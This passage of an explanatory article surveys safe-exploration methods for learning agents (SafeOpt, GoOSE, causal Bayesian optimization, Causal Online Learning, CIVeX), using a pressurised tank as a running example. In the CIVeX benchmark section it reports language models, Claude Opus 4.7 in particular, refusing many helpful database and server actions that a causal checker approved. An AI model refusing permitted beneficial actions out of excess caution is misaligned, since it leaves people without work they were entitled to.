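SafeOpt is the best-known method of this kind. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* and tested it on film recommendations and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. It requires a safety limit, at least one setting the designers know to be safe, a Gaussian process, and an assumption about how sharply results can change from one setting to the next.

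A Gaussian process gives, for each untried setting, a predicted value and a margin of error that grows with distance from the data. How fast the margin grows depends on the kernel, a formula for how closely the results at two settings should resemble each other. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where the length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which results stay similar. Suppose the agent begins with a standard deviation of 1 bar at every power and takes one perfect reading at 4 kW. If ℓ is 1 kW, its standard deviation is now 0.47 bar at 4.5 kW, 0.80 bar at 5 kW and 0.99 bar at 6 kW. If ℓ is 4 kW, the standard deviation at 5 kW is only 0.25 bar. The length scale is an assumption about the tank, and an agent whose length scale is too long will be overconfident.

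SafeOpt then repeats four steps, which look like this for the tank:

1. For each power, the agent computes a range of plausible pressures, from β standard deviations below the prediction to β above it. It keeps only the part that overlaps with earlier ranges, so a range can shrink but never widen.
2. It certifies a new power x′ if some power x that is already safe satisfies u(x) + L|x′ − x| ≤ 4. Here u(x) is the top of the range at x, and L is the most that the pressure can rise per kilowatt.
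3. Among the certified powers, it picks out those that might be the best for the task and those that might enlarge the region. A power belongs to the second group, the expanders, if a reading at the favourable end of its range would certify something new.
4. It tests whichever of these powers has the widest range, adds the reading to its data and starts again.

The agent therefore tests only settings whose worst plausible result is acceptable. It can also ignore much of the region it has certified. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) shows that reducing uncertainty at the expanders is enough to explore as far as the assumptions allow. If every range contains the true value and L is correct, the agent never tests an unsafe setting and eventually comes close to the best setting it can reach safely. Confounding is not a problem because the agent sets the power itself.

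### SafeOpt on the tank

A simplified version shows what can go wrong. The agent assumes that the pressure rises by at most 1 bar per kilowatt, and it allows 0.2 bar for error in each reading. It tests 4 kW and reads 3.0 bar. The true pressure is at most 3.2 bar, which is 0.8 bar below the 4-bar limit, so the agent certifies everything up to 4.8 kW. It then tests 4.8 kW and reads 3.4 bar. The true pressure is at most 3.6 bar, which leaves 0.4 bar, so the agent certifies everything up to 5.2 kW. When it tests 5.2 kW, the vent has stuck, so the pressure reaches 5.6 bar and the tank bursts.

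Both readings were accurate and the arithmetic was correct, but the agent's assumption about the slope was wrong. The pressure rises by 2.1 bar between 5 and 5.2 kW, and the agent had allowed for only 0.2. The assumption had seemed cautious because it was twice the slope that the readings showed. Smaller steps would not have helped, because any test above 5 kW, however slightly, bursts the tank.

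A larger L would have prevented the burst if the vent had stuck gradually. If the extra 2 bar had built up evenly between 5 and 5.1 kW, the steepest slope would have been 20.5 bar per kilowatt, and an agent that set L to this value would never burst the tank. But after its first reading at 4 kW, it could safely add only 0.04 kW, and it would need about 40 tests to get to 5 kW instead of two. No finite L is large enough for a vent that sticks all at once.

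The margin for gauge error is also an assumption. It held in this example, but the gauge's standard deviation is 0.2 bar, so about one reading in six is too low by more than the margin. The agent can fix this by averaging repeated readings. With 16 readings at each power, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.05 bar. Repeated readings can't test the assumption about the slope, because they don't show what happens at a power the agent has never tried.

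### Testing only what matters

SafeOpt and StageOpt both run many of their tests at the edge of the safe region. StageOpt, the method in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), enlarges the region as far as it can before looking for the best setting. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause argued that testing at the edge this much is wasteful, because an agent often doesn't need to know where the whole edge is. In one of their examples, StageOpt kept testing near the limit even though the best setting was already inside the certified region.

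Their method, GoOSE, can be added to any ordinary algorithm for optimization or planning, which need not be safe itself. That algorithm suggests an action, and the agent takes it if it is in the certified region. Otherwise, the agent tests safe actions that are informative about the suggestion until it can either certify the suggestion or rule it out. If it rules the suggestion out, it asks for a new one. GoOSE keeps track of two regions. The pessimistic region contains the actions that are safe even if the worst plausible values are true, and the agent acts only there. The optimistic region contains every action that could still turn out to be safe, and suggestions must come from it.

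A moving robot may be safe in a place that it cannot safely leave. GoOSE therefore removes from both regions any place that the robot could not safely reach or leave, a requirement similar to Moldovan and Abbeel's. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent takes only safe actions, and that in the worst case it needs no more tests than the limit they derived for exploring the whole reachable region.

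They tested GoOSE in simulation, first on 800 artificial grid worlds, where it found a first safe path to the goal with about 2.5 times fewer samples than their own earlier method, from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, which can't take a goal into account. They then used maps of 16 places on Mars, with four pairs of start and goal on each. The simulated rover could climb slopes of 30°, but they set the limit at 25° to be careful. The table gives each result as a percentage of the earlier method's. SEO, the other method in the comparison, plans towards a goal but isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

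| Mars maps | Samples to first path | Cost of the route explored | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 30% | 12.7% | 38% |
| SEO | 38% | 0.7% | 518% |

Turchetta and colleagues present the gain as efficiency, but fewer tests near the edge should also make an agent safer, because a wrong assumption does the most damage there. If the tank's job needed only 3 kW, an agent using GoOSE would have no reason to go near 5 kW and might never encounter the vent.

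### When actions have random results

GoOSE assumes that an action takes the agent where it meant to go, but a rover on sand may slide, and a robot that pushes a bottle can't be sure how the bottle will move. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) extended GoOSE to such cases in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*. They call a state completely safe if it meets three conditions. The state must be within the limits. The agent must be able to get back from it to the region it started from without leaving the limits, whatever random slips occur. Every state the agent might reach while trying to return must also be within the limits and allow a return.

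The last condition shrinks the region the agent can use. If the power delivered by the tank's heater could be off by up to 0.3 kW from the power requested, an agent that had certified powers up to 4.8 kW could request at most 4.5 kW.

Shinde and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot crossing a landscape with craters and similar hazards. Each move had only a 35% chance of going as intended, and otherwise the robot slid off diagonally. Their method reached the goal without breaking the safety limit in all 80 trials. GoOSE, which they had modified to check each step and replan, succeeded in 35% of trials and broke the safety limit in the other 65%.

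A second version handles continuous movement but drops the guaranteed return. Over 425 trials per method, it broke the limit in 6.8% and reached the goal in 70%, while GoOSE broke the limit in 50% and reached the goal in 42%. When the agent was allowed to lower β whenever it got stuck, success rose to 88% and violations to 9.9%. Shinde and colleagues attribute the remaining violations mainly to poorly chosen Gaussian process parameters, such as the length scale.

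Shinde and colleagues also had a simulated robot arm push its way past containers that looked identical but weighed anything from 0.25 to 5 kg. Tipping a container by more than about 18° counted as a violation. The Gaussian process normally becomes useless once an object moves, because the old readings refer to its old position, so they recorded the arm's position relative to each object. Over 55 trials, their method succeeded in 82% and tipped something too far in 3.6%. When they set it to assume more randomness, it had no violations but succeeded in only 76% of trials. The version without randomness succeeded in 36% and had violations in 51%.

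A real arm with a spatula also reached its goal through two arrangements of Pringles cans weighted with rocks and foam, without tipping any can too far. An arm that moved without regard for safety knocked the cans over. This comparison shows that the method can work on real equipment, but it doesn't give a failure rate. The method also doesn't account for one object pushing another, and its designers have to specify how random the movements are.

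### Confidence bounds in practice

The proofs for these methods require the right value of β, the number of standard deviations in the margin. A standard formula is

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R reflects the size of the measurement noise and γ is the most that the agent could have learned from its tests so far. B is an upper limit on the norm of the unknown function, a number that is larger the more the function varies and the more sharply it does so. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, knew of no implementation that used such a formula. Programmers had picked a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the guarantee. Turchetta and colleagues used 3, and Stenger and colleagues found that 2 or 3 was still usual in 2026.

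To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the formula gives a β above 10. With β set to 2, the true function left the margin in at least one place in 27% of data sets on average. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 tests per run.

| How the agent certifies settings | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation (average) | Runs with a violation (worst function) | Final performance |
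|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| Computed β, norm set too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| Computed β, correct norm (10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Computed β, norm set too high (20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Limits on slope and noise only | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

With β = 2, the average rate of violations looks tolerable, but a user has only one function and can't know in advance whether it is one with frequent violations. The three middle rows show the first repair that Fiedler and colleagues propose, computing β from a newer formula that needs no estimate of γ. This works if the user knows the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive it from what an engineer would normally know about a system. A guess that is too low leads to accidents, and one that is too high often prevents the agent from exploring at all.

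Their second repair, in the last row, no longer relies on the Gaussian process for safety. The agent certifies a setting only if the latest reading, plus the largest possible measurement error, plus the slope times the distance, stays within the limit. The tank's agent used the same rule. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which certified setting to test next, so a bad model makes the search slower but not dangerous. A limit on slope is also much easier for an engineer to understand than a norm. But Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope from the true function and added 10%, so the row of zeros shows how the method performs when its main assumption is true, unlike in the tank example. They also warn against estimating the slope during the run, since every test used for the estimate would already have to be safe.

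Later work has tried to remove the remaining assumptions one at a time. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) attempts to estimate the unknown norm from samples. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) covers several kinds of measurement noise, but the user still has to know the norm. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) needs no assumption about the function, but it allows violations at a nonzero rate that the user chooses. This makes it of little use for a tank that would burst after a single violation.

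Stenger and colleagues nevertheless list successful uses of these methods on real quadrotors, pendulums and walking robots. They regard a constant β as a useful form of caution that doesn't guarantee safety. They also cite a case in which wrong Gaussian process parameters led to safety violations. Many teams now fix those parameters before they start, though it isn't always clear how to choose them for an unexplored system.

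### Safe starts and separate regions

All these methods need at least one action that is safe before the agent has learned anything. Turchetta and colleagues point out that without one, the agent may fail at its first step. More generally, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assuming something about how the system behaves.

The tank has an obvious safe start, with the heater off. A drone has to start with a controller that already keeps it in the air, as in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015). But a safe start doesn't protect the agent later. If the tank's agent began at 0 kW and always tested the highest power it had certified, it would go to 2.8, 4.2 and 4.9 kW, and then burst the tank at 5.25 kW.

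The starting point also limits which settings the agent can ever certify as safe. Suppose the vent stuck only between 5 and 5.4 kW. Powers from 5.4 to 6 kW would then be safe, but an agent that started from 0 kW and made correct assumptions would never certify them, because the safe region grows outward from settings already certified and can't cross an unsafe gap. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) and *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore both compare the agent with the best result it could reach from its starting point through safe tests alone. An agent can match that result and still miss a much better setting on the other side of the gap.

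If an engineer could supply a second safe starting point beyond the gap, that would solve the problem. Otherwise the agent has to take a risk. The method in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) treats a setting as safe if its best plausible result is acceptable, even if its worst is not. This lets the agent move between separate regions and makes the search practical when there are many parameters to adjust at once. However, some of the tests will break the safety limit.

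## What can be learned without the risky experiment

SafeOpt and its successors learn only by testing settings. But if people have been running a system for years, an agent may be able to calculate from their records what an action would do before anyone tries it. It may also be able to experiment on a different, safer variable and infer the original action's effect from the result. Both approaches rely on a causal graph and can fail if the graph is wrong.

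### Calculating an effect from records

An effect is identifiable if an agent can compute it from the causal graph and enough observations, without performing the intervention. This is possible when every causal model that fits both the graph and the observations implies the same effect.

The most common method is back-door adjustment. The agent finds a set of variables, Z, that accounts for all the confounding between X and Y. It compares cases that share the same value of Z, then averages the results according to how common each value is. Huang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, give the formula as

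E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] Pr(Z = z),

where E stands for the average. Z has to block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X, and it must not include anything that X affects.

Suppose a second tank is identical to the first but stands outdoors, where the sun adds 0.8 bar on hot days. Its operator knows this and usually chooses a lower power on those days. The records cover 50 hot days and 50 cool ones.

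| Weather | Days at 2 kW | Pressure at 2 kW | Days at 4 kW | Pressure at 4 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 40 | 2.8 bar | 10 | 3.8 bar |
| Cool | 10 | 2.0 bar | 40 | 3.0 bar |

If the agent ignores the weather, it finds an average of 2.64 bar at 2 kW and 3.16 bar at 4 kW. The heater then seems to add only 0.26 bar per kilowatt, about half the true figure, because the operator's caution hides the rest. With back-door adjustment, the agent gives hot and cool days equal weight at each power, since they are equally common:

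- At 2 kW, 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.4 bar.
- At 4 kW, 0.5 × 3.8 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 3.4 bar.

The difference is 1 bar for 2 kW, which gives the correct value of 0.5 bar per kilowatt. The agent has learned this without adjusting the heater.

An average can still mislead an agent about safety. At 5 kW, the outdoor tank would average 3.9 bar, just under the limit, but it would reach 4.3 bar on a hot day and burst. The agent therefore has to look at hot days separately, which it can do because the records include the weather.

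If nobody had recorded the weather, the effect would not be identifiable. The records would fit both a tank whose heater adds 0.26 bar per kilowatt on average and one whose heater adds 0.5 bar while the weather hides half of it. More records of the same kind would not distinguish between the two.

Back-door adjustment also needs examples of each setting at each value of Z. In the clinic described earlier, no patient younger than 0.8 received treatment 0, so an agent that knew everyone's age still could not calculate how these patients would respond to it. The records of the original tank have the same gap above 5 kW, so even an agent with a correct graph could not calculate what happens there.

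### Experimenting on another variable

When observation alone can't reveal the effect of X on Y, an experiment on a different variable, Z, may reveal it. Bareinboim and Pearl's *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments* (2012) works out exactly when this is possible and gives an algorithm that finds a formula for the effect whenever one exists. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives an example from research on retirement plans. Researchers can't set how much a person knows about a plan, but they can offer people money to encourage them to find out.

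Suppose a manager sets a daily production target for the tank, and the operator considers it when choosing the power. Weather affects both the target and the pressure, while staffing affects both the target and the operator's choice. If the agent sets the target at random, neither weather nor staffing can influence it, and the average pressure at each power is the true effect of that power. Comparing days with the same target doesn't remove the confounding, because weather and staffing become related among those days, just as X and Z do in X → Y ← Z.

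The agent never controls the heater in this experiment, and an operator who knows about the vent will stay at or below 5 kW whatever the target, so the agent learns nothing about 5.5 kW. This kind of substitute makes an experiment safer when the danger comes from forcing a variable to a value. It doesn't help when the value itself is dangerous, because the agent can see the value's effects only if it occurs.

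Researchers can also easily misjudge which substitute will work. In *Fast Proxy Experiment Design for Causal Effect Identification*, Elahi, Akbari and colleagues (2024) consider patients who take drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function. Doctors can't experiment with the blood-pressure and kidney drugs, because these control immediate threats to life, but they can vary the diabetes drug more safely. Elahi, Akbari and colleagues first state that varying the diabetes drug would reveal the combined effect of the other two drugs on heart disease, but later state that an experiment on the blood-pressure drug would reveal the combined effect of the diabetes and kidney drugs.

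The paper's test for identifiability supports only the later version. Hidden common causes link the blood-pressure drug to both the kidney drug and blood pressure, and varying the diabetes drug leaves those links in place. So the safe experiment would not answer the original question, and the experiment that works involves a drug that doctors can't safely vary.

### Choosing experiments by cost

If several experiments would make an effect identifiable, an agent can look for the one with the lowest cost. *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification* (2022) assigns a cost to intervening on each variable, with zero cost for observation and infinite cost for any variable that nobody may intervene on. Finding the lowest-cost set of experiments can be very slow, but Elahi and colleagues sped up the search considerably by translating it into standard problems for which good software already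 exists.

An infinite cost is a simple way to forbid an experiment, but this scheme gives a variable the same cost whatever value it is set to. Setting the heater to 1 kW has the same cost as setting it to 6 kW, so designers must either forbid all experiments on the heater or allow the one that bursts the tank.

Jamshidi, Etesami and Kiyavash (2024), in *Confounded Budgeted Causal Bandits*, do let the amount of budget an intervention uses depend on the value it sets. Their agent has a fixed budget. Observing uses 1 unit, and intervening uses more. Where effects are identifiable, the agent uses observations to improve its estimates for interventions it has rarely tried. However, the version that tries to earn high rewards while learning starts by performing every available intervention once, including the one that bursts the tank, before it has learned anything.

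Giving each experiment a price is a poor way to represent the damage it might do. The agent knows the price before it acts and can stop when its budget runs out. But it may not know how much damage an action will do, and the damage from a single accident can exceed the whole budget.

Most research on choosing interventions considers how many experiments are run or what they cost. In *From Observation to Orientation*, Elrefaey and Pan (2025) review 13 earlier works on designing experiments to find a causal graph. By their account, four explicitly include the cost of interventions, and the others mainly try to limit how many experiments the agent runs or how many variables it disturbs. They mention no method that models the harm an experiment might do. Their own method resolves as many uncertain arrows as possible in each round within a budget.

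Reducing the number of experiments can make each one more dangerous. *FOCUS* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that starts with no data and tries to find both the graph and the strength of each arrow from as few samples as possible. In each round, it either observes or sets one variable to a value within a permitted range. Xu and Zhang proved that for linear systems with bell-shaped noise, the agent needs only the two ends of that range. The information that separates two possible models is a convex quadratic function of the setting, so a mixture of the two extremes is at least as informative as any value in between.

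If the permitted range for the tank were 0 to 6 kW, the agent would test 0 and 6 kW and skip all the safer powers in between. After t rounds, it also returns to every action it has tried fewer than √t times, so it would try each extreme about 31 times in 1,000 rounds. Xu and Zhang mention patients receiving inferior treatments as one reason to stop a trial early, but their method has no term for harm, so its safety depends entirely on whoever chooses the permitted range.

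One earlier method, from *Constrained Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Aglietti, Malek and colleagues, 2023), did include limits on side effects. It looks for the best intervention in a known causal graph while keeping other variables within those limits. In one example, the goal is to lower a marker of prostate disease by adjusting aspirin, statins and calorie intake without letting body mass index get too high. The agent uses the graph to discard interventions that can't help. It then models the effects of the rest with Gaussian processes and favours tests that look useful and likely to stay within the limits.

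This reduces the number of tests that break a limit but doesn't rule them out. The limits apply to average values, so the outdoor tank at 5 kW, which averages 3.9 bar, would count as acceptable.

### Using records to find a safe start

Causal Online Learning starts from a causal graph and a period of observation, whereas SafeOpt needs a safe setting from its designers. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) develops the method for the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations. In a cloud version, much of the equipment in this part is software running on shared servers, so operators can change how much computing power each piece gets. Too little slows the network, and too much wastes electricity.

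Their network has four base stations, and its causal graph contains 220 variables and 367 arrows. They drew the graph from their knowledge of how the network was built. A setting is safe if the network meets its requirements with at least a chosen probability, which was 80% in all the experiments.

The method works as follows:

1. The agent watches the network and records its settings, load and performance.
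2. For each setting whose effect is identifiable, it calculates the probability that the network would meet its requirements. The settings that reach 80% form the starting region.
3. It gives these estimates to a Gaussian process as a starting point, in place of a blank guess.
4. It picks the setting in the region with the most uncertainty per unit of cost, tries it, and watches what happens. It then updates the Gaussian process and redraws the region, leaving a margin for error.

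In one of Hammar and colleagues' examples, the agent works out how a base station's processor allocation affects its electricity use. It does this by adjusting for the previous allocation, as it would adjust for the weather at the outdoor tank.

The user chooses the probability that the region contains only safe settings, but the proof of this guarantee relies on the same kind of Gaussian process bound that Fiedler and colleagues found hard to apply in practice. The agent chooses the starting region less cautiously than later ones, because it includes any setting whose estimate reaches 80%, however uncertain that estimate is.

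### The simulated server

Hammar and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated server whose response time had to stay below 50 milliseconds. The server responds fastest when processor and memory are both at half their maximum, and it slows as either moves away from that point. They compared Causal Online Learning with two reinforcement learning methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, over ten runs each. The table shows how many unsafe interventions each method made before it settled.

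| Method | Steady load | Changing load |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Online Learning | 6 | 20 |
| CPO | 60,342 | 23,412 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63,272 | 64,293 |

The gap is very large, but the methods had different purposes. Causal Online Learning mapped the safe region. The other two had no causal graph and searched for a policy that used as little processor and memory as possible while respecting the limit. Both belong to a family of methods that enforce a limit only on average, so they were not required to avoid every violation while learning.

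The count also seems to leave out any violations during the ten steps of observation, when the simulation set the processor and memory at random, mostly near their extremes. By the simulation's formula, about 70% of such settings break the limit at average load. Those ten steps would therefore include about seven violations, slightly more than the six the method later caused.

The graph added little here because nothing in the simulation confounds the settings with the response time. The effect of each setting on response time is therefore the same as its association with response time in the records.

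### The 5G testbed

The more realistic test used a real 5G software system on two servers, with simulated radio links. Hammar and colleagues collected 168 hours of measurements before the agent made its first intervention. They call this passive observation, but the settings were being changed throughout. Processor allocations varied between 0.6 and 1.0 cores, and the threshold for moving phones between base stations varied between 0 and 5.

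In the first scenario, the agent had to find safe processor allocations between 0.3 and 3 cores. Data speeds had to stay above 5 megabits per second and power use below 95 watts for 20 steps of about 15 seconds each. The records covered only about 15% of this range. The causal estimates were accurate there and very uncertain elsewhere, so the agent needed several unsafe interventions to learn the rest. Starting without the causal estimates made little difference.

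In the second scenario, the agent chose the threshold for moving a phone to a neighbouring base station. A threshold set too low moves phones too often, while one set too high leaves some stations overloaded. Variation in packet delay had to stay below 3.75 milliseconds for five steps. This time, the records covered every threshold the agent could choose. The causal estimates were accurate from the start, and the agent learned the region with about a tenth as much data as it needed without them. Hammar and colleagues show a run in which every intervention was safe.

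The second result is the most encouraging, but the agent needed so few experiments because the 168 hours of records already covered the whole range. If whoever varied the threshold did so independently of the load, those hours amounted to an experiment, and the graph had little confounding to remove. The comparison also doesn't separate the value of the graph from the value of the data. Doing so would require an agent with the same records but no graph.

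The guarantee was fairly weak as well. The confidence level on the testbed was 0.7, which allows a 30% chance that the estimated region contains unsafe settings. Even a setting that truly belongs in the region may break the requirements one time in five. This may be acceptable for a test network, where a failure means a slow connection, but not for a tank.

Hammar and colleagues suggest that an operator could prevent all unsafe interventions by setting the confidence to 1. But this would make the margin of error in their formula infinite, so the agent could never certify any setting.

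### Checking one action at a time

Some agents make separate decisions rather than searching a range of settings. For example, an agent built on a language model might restart a server, delete old logs or change a database. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a program that checks each such action before it runs. The program treats the action as an intervention, consults a causal graph that people have supplied, and returns one of four verdicts.

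| Verdict | Is the effect identifiable? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | Yes | The benefit is positive even at the low end of the estimate, and the cost is within a limit |
| Reject | Yes | The low end of the estimate is negative, or the cost is too high |
| Experiment | No | The action is cheap and reversible |
| Abstain | No | The action is expensive or irreversible |

In Rovai's example, an agent proposes adding an index to a database table, which should speed up searches. Tables with more searches and writes are more likely to have an index already, and this traffic also affects speed. CIVeX adjusts for the traffic and estimates that the index would save 3.10 milliseconds. The low end of the estimate is 2.85 milliseconds and the cost is within the limit, so the verdict is "execute". If the causal graph also showed a hidden common cause of indexing and speed, CIVeX could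 not calculate the effect, and its verdict would be to experiment or abstain.

CIVeX allows an experiment only when the possible loss is small and the action can be undone, because the agent can't yet tell whether the action helps or harms. When the effect is identifiable from the records, they provide some evidence of a benefit. Without that evidence, the only protection is a limit on how much the agent can lose. If someone can undo the experiment, the agent doesn't have to judge its safety in advance.

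But somebody has to label each action as reversible or irreversible. An engineer who believed the simple rule for the tank would label 5.5 kW reversible, since the agent could switch the heater off again. CIVeX also doesn't require reversibility for actions that it approves outright. It bases that approval on the average benefit, so it could approve an irreversible action that usually helps but in rare cases causes a disaster.

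### What the error bound covers

Rovai proved that CIVeX has at most a 5% chance of approving an action that is harmful on average. The proof assumes that the graph is correct, that the records include enough cases with and without the action, that one case doesn't affect another, and that the statistical estimate is sound.

More than 5% of approved actions can be harmful even when the bound holds. If an agent proposes 950 harmful actions and 50 helpful ones, CIVeX could approve 47 of the harmful ones and all 50 helpful ones without breaking the bound, and almost half of the approved actions would then be harmful. The bound is most useful when the agent mostly proposes helpful actions.

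### How CIVeX performed

Rovai built a benchmark of simulated tasks in six areas, including database changes, server restarts and log deletion. About half of the proposed actions were harmful. The harder of its two versions had 840 actions and a hidden confounder that made harmful actions look helpful in the records and helpful ones look harmful. The table gives results for this version as percentages of all actions. The score rewards correct decisions according to the size of the action's effect, and it penalizes approving a harmful action more than missing a helpful one.

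| Method | Harmful actions executed | Helpful actions executed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0% | 54.5% | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 39.4% | 2.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning in steps | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning in steps | 0% | 20.0% | 1.65 |
| Refusing everything | 0% | 0% | 0.99 |
| Trusting the recorded association | 28.3% | 6.9% | −0.27 |

The language models received the same graph and a summary of the same data. Opus was as safe as CIVeX but refused many actions that CIVeX tested and then approved.

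In this version, CIVeX did better than refusing everything only because it could run experiments. When Rovai replaced the "experiment" verdict with "abstain", CIVeX approved nothing and its score fell to 0.99. Approving nothing was the right response to a hidden confounder, but it means the records alone did not justify any action. The experiments were ideal, because the simulation supplied a perfectly randomized trial whenever one was available.

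Under milder confounding, CIVeX's caution made it miss helpful actions. It approved only 29.6% of all actions, although 49.7% were helpful, whereas trusting the recorded association gave perfect results. Neither method approved a harmful action.

Rovai also tested CIVeX on data from outside the benchmark, including a dataset that combined real information about infants in a US health programme with simulated outcomes. CIVeX approved harmful treatments in 10 of 7,470 decisions (0.13%), whereas treating everyone would have been harmful in 6.5% of cases. It also approved almost every helpful treatment. The test used the standard graph for this dataset. It was relatively easy because 93.5% of the treatments were helpful.

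The other dataset came from ZOZO, a Japanese online clothes shop that had recorded how often customers clicked on recommended items. Some of the recommendations were made at random, so Rovai could check the right answer for 48 items. CIVeX approved no bad items, and according to the paper's abstract, it came within 0.1 percentage points of perfect knowledge on both outside datasets. But in the detailed results, it was right about only 56.2% of the shop's items, the same as a naive method.

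The naive method's results imply that 27 of the 48 items (56.2%) were bad. CIVeX avoided all 27 and scored 56.2% overall, so it must have approved none of the 21 good ones. A method that refused everything would have scored the same. The result is consistent with CIVeX being safe, but it doesn't show that CIVeX is useful on real records.

### When the graph is wrong

Causal Online Learning and CIVeX both take their graph as given. Huang and colleagues distinguish two problems such methods can face. If the graph is right but the effect is not identifiable, a sound method detects this and treats the effect as unknown. If the graph is wrong, the method may calculate a precise but false answer without any warning. Their survey lists robustness to errors in the graph as an open problem. In their own tests, these errors could substantially change which method performed best, and a method that used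 no graph was sometimes competitive.

If Causal Online Learning used a graph that left out the weather for the outdoor tank, the agent would conclude from its records that the heater adds 0.26 bar per kilowatt. It would expect 3.42 bar at 5 kW and might include every power up to about 7.2 kW in its starting region. Later experiments would correct the mistake, but only if the tank survived the first one. Using records saves experiments but can introduce this error, which SafeOpt avoids because it does not use them. Hammar and colleagues did not test their method with a wrong graph.

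In the original tests of CIVeX, Rovai removed some known confounders from the graph but added a mark to show that hidden confounding remained. CIVeX made no harmful approvals, because the mark indicated that the effect couldn't be calculated. In *Who Verifies the Graph?* (Rovai, 2026), the graph contained mistakes that a careless expert might make, with no mark to warn of them.

| Mistake in the graph | Harmful actions executed | Helpful actions executed |
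|---|---|---|
| None, with a hidden confounder | 0% | 38.0% |
| Hidden confounder left out | 15.3% | 1.5% |
| None, with an intermediate variable | 0% | 51.1% |
| One arrow of the intermediate variable reversed | 48.9% | 0% |

The percentages are again shares of all proposed actions, with 1,050 in each row. When the hidden confounder's influence was weak, leaving it out was harmless and even improved the score, since CIVeX no longer ran unnecessary experiments. But when the confounder was somewhat stronger than in the table, more than 40% of all actions were harmful approvals. CIVeX cannot tell these cases apart because the graph omits the confounder's strength.

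The reversed arrow did more damage because it made CIVeX adjust for something that the action changes. Suppose the tank's agent had records, including whether the vent was stuck, from a stronger test tank that survived powers above 5 kW. The correct graph is heater → vent → pressure, plus a direct arrow from heater to pressure. If someone reversed the arrow between heater and vent, the vent would look like a confounder. The agent would then compare only cases with the vent in the same state, find that the heater adds 0.5 bar per kilowatt, and conclude that going from 5 to 5.5 kW adds 0.25 bar, an estimate that omits the vent's 2 bar.

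### Checking the graph

Observations can expose some mistakes in a causal graph. A graph usually implies that certain variables are unrelated once others are held fixed, and an agent can test this. Hammar and colleagues ran such tests on their network and found nothing that contradicted the graph. This is reassuring, but a test can also find no contradiction because there is too little data to detect a link.

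*Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) reports that experts' causal graphs can fail a surprisingly high share of these tests on real data. Some failures come from hidden confounders and others from false alarms in the tests, so a failed test doesn't always mean the graph is wrong.

Other graphs can't fail because they have no testable implications (*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, 2024). The outdoor tank's correct graph is one of them, because weather, heater and pressure are all directly linked. Reversing the arrow between heater and vent produces another, and no amount of observation could reveal the mistake, because heater, vent and pressure are also all directly linked.

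An experiment can reveal errors in the causal graph. Rovai added a step in which CIVeX checks each action it is about to approve against a randomized trial with 500 samples, and refuses if the results clearly disagree. When a trial was available for every action, this caught all the harmful approvals caused by the missing confounder and the reversed arrow. When the graph that left out the confounder was correct, the check raised only two false alarms in 555 approvals.

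The check did not recover the helpful actions that CIVeX had wrongly rejected because of the missing confounder. To recover them, Rovai had to run trials on the rejected actions too. This took 741 trials for 1,050 actions, as many as CIVeX needed with the correct graph, so the incomplete graph had only hidden the need for those experiments.

A safe trial was available for only about 70% of the actions in the benchmark. Rovai notes that the check fails for irreversible actions, where it matters most, and CIVeX can then guarantee no harm only by refusing any action it can't test. Checking a prediction about the tank at 5.5 kW would require running a tank at that power.

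## Limiting how surprised the agent can be

An agent that has no safe way to test an action can still track how well its model predicts results. It can refuse actions whose results the model can't predict well, and stop when a result doesn't match the prediction. Both safeguards use surprise, a measure of how improbable an observation is under the agent's model.

### Measuring surprise

Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare 18 mathematical definitions. Some measure how wrong a prediction was, while others measure how likely it is that the environment has changed or how far the agent's beliefs moved. Some also take account of how confident the agent was. The standard definition, Shannon surprise, is

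surprise = −ln p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the agent's model gave to the result y of action x. For a continuous quantity such as pressure, p is a density. The unit is the nat. A result with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.7 nats, and a one-in-a-thousand result has 6.9.

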